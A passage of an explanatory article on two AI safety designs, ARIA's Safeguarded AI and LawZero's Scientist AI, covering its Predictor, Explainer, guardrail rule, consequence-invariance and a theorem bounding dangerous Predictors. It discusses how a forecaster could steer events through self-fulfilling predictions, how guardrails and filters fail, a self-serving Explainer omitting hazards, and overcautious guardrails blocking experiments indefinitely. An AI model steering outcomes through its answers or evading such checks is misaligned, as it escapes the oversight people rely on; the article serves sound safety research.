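It then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The gatekeeper was supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than open access through a chatbot. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, this depended on the hypothesis that developers might withhold high-risk models from the public, which turned out to be false. In a thesis published in May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become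 less likely. The programme now aims to help society withstand powerful AI, for example by making critical software harder to attack.

Software is better suited to proofs, because people wrote the rules that a program follows and can state them exactly. In an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people aboard. The main obstacle was that the work of proving grew quickly with the size of the system, and ARIA hopes AI can reduce that work. But by moving to software, ARIA's programme has postponed the harder problem of building a trustworthy model of the physical and social world.

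By December 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The earlier work on physical systems has produced preliminary results. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now testing possible systems with industrial partners. ARIA has not announced a completed demonstration in which an untrusted AI runs a real physical system under a certificate of this kind. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

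## Scientist AI and its disinterested predictor

Safeguarded AI relies on people to write or audit its world model. Scientist AI, a design from the Montreal nonprofit LawZero, would instead train a neural network to be the world model and rely on the training method to keep goals out of it. LawZero's founder, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, introduced the design with colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the design's safety.

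The design takes physics as its model. The laws of motion predict where a planet will be, regardless of where anyone wants it to be. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) describes the aim as completely separating goals from understanding of the world.

Bengio and colleagues think that today's language models pick up unwanted goals by imitating people, who have goals, and by earning rewards for the effects of their answers. Such rewards can also distort how confident a model sounds. LawZero would change the training data to prevent imitation and change the training signal to remove the rewards.

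### Recording who said what

A language model learns from text as people wrote it, mistakes included. LawZero would rewrite the text first, in a step it calls *contextualization*. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems go into the dataset as facts. Everything else goes in as a *communication act*, a record that a source made a statement at a particular time and place. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true.

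The network then has to judge how likely the claim is to be true. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of being safe, and its owner's press office announces that it is safe. The press office would say so 99% of the time if the bridge were safe and 95% of the time if it were not, so by Bayes' rule the probability rises only to 90.4%. An independent inspector might say "safe" 95% of the time for a safe bridge and 10% of the time for an unsafe one, so the inspector's word alone would raise the probability to 98.8%. If a thousand websites copy the press release, an ordinary language model learns that "safe" is the usual way to finish the sentence, while a Bayesian with a record of each copy and its source learns almost nothing new about the bridge.

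Users can then ask separately whether the press office would call the bridge safe and whether the bridge is safe. The dataset contains few direct observations that would teach the network to answer the second kind of question, so Bengio and colleagues require the network to consider "the bridge is safe" as a possible hidden cause whenever it explains why someone wrote those words.

The Scientist AI proposal specifies what contextualization has to achieve but does not give an algorithm for it. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio mentioned the risk that the network's hidden statements could drift from their ordinary meanings. For example, "The bridge is safe" might come to mean something closer to "officials would call the bridge safe".

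### The Predictor and the Explainer

The network at the centre of the design is the *Predictor*, $Q$. It takes a statement $y$ and a context $x$, and gives the probability that $y$ is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. Training pushes $Q$ towards the Bayesian posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

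where $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is a prior over causal models of the world, intended to be broad and to favour simple ones. The training loss is zero only if $Q$ equals $P_n$ for every query. The formula has no term for a goal.

No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so the design includes an *Explainer*, a second model that proposes hidden facts that might matter. If the question is whether the city will close the bridge this year, the Explainer might propose "the bearings are cracked". Suppose the Predictor puts the probability of cracked bearings at 20%, and the probability of closure at 70% if they are cracked and 5% if they are not. The overall probability of closure is then $0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 18\%$. If the Predictor had answered 5% when asked directly about closure, training would penalise the inconsistency.

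A network might still contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal. AI safety researchers call the problem of extracting such knowledge *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio does not claim to solve it. He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor will almost never give a confident answer when the posterior is uncertain. It may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the answer, but people can rely on its confident answers. An overseer can treat "unknown" as a reason not to act.

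We can rarely be certain whether a plan will cause harm, so Bengio asks about the probability of harm instead. The statement "the posterior probability that this plan will cause an accident is below 1%" is either true or false once the prior and the dataset are fixed.

### Agency in ordinary code

The Predictor only returns numbers. A *scaffold*, a program that people can read and audit, determines which queries the Predictor receives and how its outputs are used. Any agency the whole system has is supposed to come from the scaffold.

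Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event $H$. The Predictor then estimates the probability of $H$ if the scaffold releases the answer $q$, and if it releases nothing. The scaffold withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release nothing}) \ge \alpha,$$

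where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $\alpha$ is a threshold. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor thinks it has a 55% chance of working and that saying so has a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, the difference is 3.7. A rise from 1% to 2% would give 0.70, and a rise from one in a million to two in a million would give 0.69. The rule therefore responds to how many times likelier the harm becomes, and treats the doubling of a tiny risk much like the doubling of a moderate one.

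The rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that this assumption fails when not answering is risky, as it might be when a doctor needs a diagnosis. The check is also an estimate, unlike the proofs that Safeguarded AI requires, so it is only as reliable as the Predictor.

The same arrangement could vet the actions of a separate, untrusted AI agent, which is the first use LawZero intends for it. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that efficient external filters cannot always recognise harmful prompts or outputs. They argue that this limits Scientist AI's value as a guardrail.

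### What training may not reward

The most important rule in the design is *consequence-invariance*. In its informal version, nothing in the training objective, the update rule or the choice of which version to keep may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. It makes no difference whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. Developers therefore may not

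- reward the Predictor for user approval, profit or any other effect of its answers;
- penalise it for effects they dislike, including harm;
- use forecasts of such effects as a training signal in place of the effects themselves;
- add the results of its own deployed answers to the dataset of the same training run;
- save several versions during training (*checkpoints*) and keep the one whose forecasts have the smallest error after deployment.

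The ban on choosing checkpoints this way rules out what looks like ordinary quality control, because such selection can favor forecasts that bring about what they predict. Suppose two checkpoints fit the dataset equally well, and both publish forecasts of bank runs, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. One tends to give a 10% chance and the other 99%. Depositors react to the forecasts, so 10% of banks suffer a run after a low forecast and 99% after a high one. The average squared error is 0.09 for the low forecasts and 0.0099 for the high ones, so developers who kept the more accurate checkpoint would keep the one whose forecasts caused more runs.

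Developers may still train the Predictor to forecast the consequences of actions, including publishing its own answers. They may also choose between checkpoints by comparing each one's error on the fixed dataset.

The formal definition relies on relabelling the future. Imagine that every fair coin tossed from now on lands the other way up. The past is unchanged, and every possible future is exactly as likely as its relabelled version. Let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of possible worlds that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged in this way, and let $\sigma Q$ be the Predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer its relabelled version. For every such $\sigma$,

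- a Predictor is consequence-invariant if $Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$ for every query;
- an objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if $J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$;
- a training process is consequence-invariant if, for any two Predictors $Q$ and $Q'$, a training step is as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as it is to turn $Q$ into $Q'$.

An objective that gave a bonus to Predictors whose answers led to heads would violate the rule of consequence invariance, because relabelling the coin would change the score. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. They apply the rule to the objective and the training process, but not to partly trained Predictors, whose errors will almost certainly be lopsided.

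In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn. If the published forecast gives a probability from ¼ to ¾ that the marker will move right, that becomes the actual probability. A Predictor could therefore steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting ¾ whenever it is to the left of 5 and ¼ whenever it is to the right. Consequence-invariance rules this out because swapping left and right is an allowed relabelling. A forecast of ¾ at position 3 therefore requires a forecast of ¼ at position −3, but steering to 5 requires ¾ at both.

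However, a Predictor that steered the marker to 0 would pass, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on having symmetries that turn a given outcome into a different, equally likely one. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. Each result of a fair coin toss has an obvious counterpart, but the equally likely counterpart of "the AI escapes human control" is much less obvious. They also say that the formal condition would be hard to check by observing a system from outside, and that its exact relationship to the informal rule is still an open question.

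### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Even if nothing rewards a Predictor for pursuing a goal, training might produce a dangerous one by accident. Bengio thinks this is unlikely and uses the game of Go to illustrate why. If about one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, random play wins with probability $0.01^{100} = 10^{-200}$. Go programs win because their training rewards winning, and LawZero's training would contain no such signal for harm.

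The 2026 paper turns this into a theorem. A Predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never releasing an answer. The theorem groups Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, so that it compares networks that are about equally accurate. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

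$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within any band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

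The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and the overall probability is a weighted average of those fractions. The theorem does not show that the two factors are small, which is the hard part.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small using the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each of them, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a fraction $10^{-20{,}000}$ of those Predictors would make all 10,000.

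The estimate is weakest in treating mistakes as independent. Neural networks generalise, so one mistaken belief, such as that cutting users off from their friends does them no harm, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of the Predictors in a band held that belief, the dangerous fraction would be 1%, because Bengio and colleagues count a Predictor as dangerous whether the harm comes from a hidden goal or from a single widespread misconception. They say that their figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence, but without independence there is much less reason to expect a tiny fraction.

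The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training can make dangerous Predictors more common only if danger happens to correlate with something training responds to, such as the shape of the loss landscape. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many within a loss band, but they could not prove the claim by searching and finding none.

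The argument also requires the exact posterior to be safe behind its own guardrail over a whole deployment, which checking each answer separately does not establish. Suppose a thousand answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, far below any sensible threshold, and the increases add up. If the disaster's probability was one in a million at the start, it rises to about 2%.

The theorem measures danger according to the posterior $P_n$, which may differ from reality. If the dataset contains no evidence of a hazard, an honest Predictor can rate a plan that triggers it as safe, much as a proof in Safeguarded AI can rest on a model that omits a factory fault. Bengio and colleagues also exclude from the theorem's scope misuse by people, uncoordinated honest mistakes, adversarial queries, rigged data or priors, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on top of the Predictor.

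### Outcomes that enter the next dataset

The dataset is fixed only within a single training run. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to record what happened after deployment and include it in the dataset for the next run. They argue that this does not give the Predictor an incentive to influence the data people collect later, because the current run does not reward it for doing so.

That deals with the incentive, but earlier decisions still determine which evidence exists. Suppose the guardrail estimates a 20% risk for one type of laboratory experiment when the real risk is 1%, and blocks every such experiment. The next dataset will contain no new results, so the next Predictor will probably repeat the estimate, and the excessive caution can last indefinitely. If the guardrail instead estimates 1% when the real risk is 20%, and approves a hundred experiments, about twenty accidents will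 correct it. The paper has no specific reply to this problem. A scaffold could occasionally approve an experiment to learn from it, which is the probing that dual control tries to plan, but someone would have to accept the risk.

Developers could also reintroduce selection between training runs if they chose the settings for their next Predictor by how well the last one performed in use. This would be the same kind of selection that they are not allowed to apply to checkpoints.

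### Who chooses the experiments

Bengio describes the Predictor as a theoretical scientist rather than an experimental one. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. The Predictor averages their predictions and has no drive to find out which theory is right. If one theory implies that a drug cures 90% of patients and the other that it cures 10%, the Predictor's estimate will stay at 50% until someone runs a trial.

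People or the scaffold therefore have to set the goal, choose what to measure, and decide whether a question is worth the expense. The Predictor can help by forecasting what each experiment might reveal. Bengio and colleagues assume that the growing dataset eventually reveals everything relevant that observation could reveal, and that nobody has selected the data to make the posterior cause a particular effect. They consider such selection difficult to do on purpose and very unlikely by accident, and leave it outside their analysis. For ordinary, well-meant choices about what to study, they rely only on the assumption that the data will be informative enough.

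A critic on an AI safety forum made a stronger objection, that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what. For example, people who take vitamins may be healthier because vitamins help or because healthy people buy them, and survey data may fit both explanations equally well. Another commenter answered that a system can learn a lot about causes by assuming that they come before their effects and that people usually describe them correctly. The critic replied that such a system would only be indexing what people already know.

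The objection goes too far, because the dataset can include randomised trials, and a system can learn from interventions that other people carried out. But the critic is right about questions that nobody has tested, which are the ones people would most want a scientist to answer.

### Tools and agents

Gwern Branwen made a more general case against passive systems in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A *tool* here answers questions and leaves decisions to people, while an *agent* acts by itself. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools in the market because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and that they will also be more intelligent. Learning itself involves choices, such as which examples to study, which calculations to run, how to design the network and which experiments to try. A system that learns to make these choices well will outperform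 one that takes its data and computation as given.

A system that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a material fails at or above an unknown threshold among 1,024 temperature settings, and each test shows whether it fails at one setting. A system that chooses its tests can find the threshold in ten tests by starting in the middle and halving the range each time. A system that receives the results of randomly chosen tests needs results for both the threshold and the setting just below it, which takes about 1,500 tests on average.

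LawZero can answer part of this. The scaffold could halve a range with a few lines of code that have no hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to search databases and run other tools, and would let a learned component choose which tools to call if it were judged only by how well it improved the approximation to the posterior. This recovers some of the advantage of choosing data and computation. But the more of these choices developers leave to learned components, the more the system resembles the agents Branwen describes, and the safety theorem covers only the Predictor.

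LawZero intends to build an agent. In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, how an honest predictor could become one. The system would estimate the probability that each action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal, then use those probabilities to choose an action. Bengio expects a modified form of training to give the agent similar guarantees, but the 2026 paper does not provide them. An agent that searches for the action with the best forecast will tend to find actions whose forecasts are too optimistic, as planners that use frozen world models do.

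The forum critic worries about a simpler route to agency, in which someone asks the system how to cure cancer and it returns a plan that includes building a powerful AI agent. The Predictor would have no goals, but people who followed the plan would still build the agent. The guardrail is supposed to catch such a plan, and Fornasiere and colleagues would also stop the public from asking what an agent would do. Both defences have to recognise the danger in the plan, and a Predictor with no goals could still fail to do so.

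### What the Explainer leaves out

If the Predictor were exactly right, the Explainer could not bias the answers by choosing which hidden facts the system considers. In the bridge example, the system considered cracked bearings and arrived at an 18% probability of closure. Suppose the Explainer had proposed "the winter will be mild" instead. An exact Predictor might give closure a 14% chance in a mild winter and 22% otherwise, with each kind of winter equally likely, and the average would still be 18%.

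A real Predictor needs an Explainer because it is only approximate. It might fail to account for the bearings unless an explanation mentions them, and so give a probability of 5% regardless of the weather. The Explainer's omissions therefore matter most where the Predictor's approximation is worst.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer only proposes statements, while the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the two to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier, and say that the component that generates ideas may even be misleading or self-serving. This works well against false suggestions, because the Predictor can give them low probabilities, but less well against missing ones, because it cannot assess an explanation that nobody has proposed. The requirement to consider whether each reported claim is true helps only when someone has already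 made the relevant claim.

The safety theorem includes the Explainer, because $Q$ is the final answer, however the system reached it. An Explainer that regularly failed to mention one hazard could make the whole Predictor dangerous. The theorem then relies on such patterns being rare, but an omission with a single cause may not be rare.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

LawZero illustrates self-fulfilling forecasts with a footballer who has to predict Brazil's World Cup results while playing for the team. The player could easily be right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. A published forecast can also bring about the outcome it predicts, even if no one intends it to.

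Return to the bank, but suppose that a high forecast now makes a run only 90% likely. If the system publishes a probability below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it publishes 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Bengio and colleagues say that a published forecast $q$ should satisfy

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \operatorname{do}(\text{publish } q)\big),$$

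where "do" means that the Predictor treats publication as an action and works out its effects. Both 10% and 90% satisfy this condition. Both have an average squared error of 0.09, so accuracy cannot decide between them, yet with a hundred such banks the choice would determine whether about ten or about ninety suffered a run.

Under the paper's proposal, the Predictor should not make this choice. During training, it only answers questions of the form "if someone published $q$, how likely would a run be?", and it isn't rewarded for what its answers cause. The scaffold then chooses between the consistent forecasts using a rule that people wrote and can audit. If the rule were to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, the scaffold would publish 10% here.

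This keeps the goal out of the Predictor, but the system as a whole now steers events. Few people would object to preventing bank runs. An election forecast that could help either candidate win is a harder case, because the scaffold's designers would need a rule for choosing between two accurate forecasts with different winners. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a neutral rule of publishing the forecast that commits least about the future. That rule gives a tie in the bank example, because 10% and 90% are equally far from 50%.

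Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose that low forecasts of a bank run make the bank careless, which raises the chance of a run to 90%, while high forecasts make it take precautions that lower the chance to 10%. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold publish the forecast that comes closest to consistency. Here that is 50%, which is still wrong by 40 percentage points, so withholding the forecast may be better.

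One early proposal on AI safety forums for dealing with similar problems was to erase a few forecasts at random before anyone could read them, and to train the system only on the accuracy of those. Another commenter pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out that self-fulfilling forecasts exist even if it had never met one in training. This does not undermine consequence-invariance, because the Predictor may know that a high forecast would cause a run, as long as training has never selected it for using that knowledge. The Predictor does need accurate answers about what would happen after forecasts that nobody published, which Fornasiere and colleagues describe as an open problem.

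### Evidence so far

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions tests of their assumptions only as proposals. LawZero's *Research* page lists a study of whether language models can detect noise in their own internal activity, but no test of a Predictor. The page is incomplete, though, since it omits the 2026 safety paper.

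Some of the proposed tests would require fairly few resources. Researchers could ask a trained Predictor the same question in factual form and as a question about what someone would say, and check that the answers differ when they should. They could also reword or translate a statement and check that the Predictor gives it the same probability. The full design trains the Predictor from random weights so that it does not start with a language model's tendency to imitate, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing language model could provide early evidence about honesty and accuracy.

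According to Wiblin's account of the interview, testing Scientist AI at the scale of the leading systems would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. Bengio suggested that Scientist AI might turn out more capable than current systems. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, the leading companies would be investing in it. Bengio answered that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.
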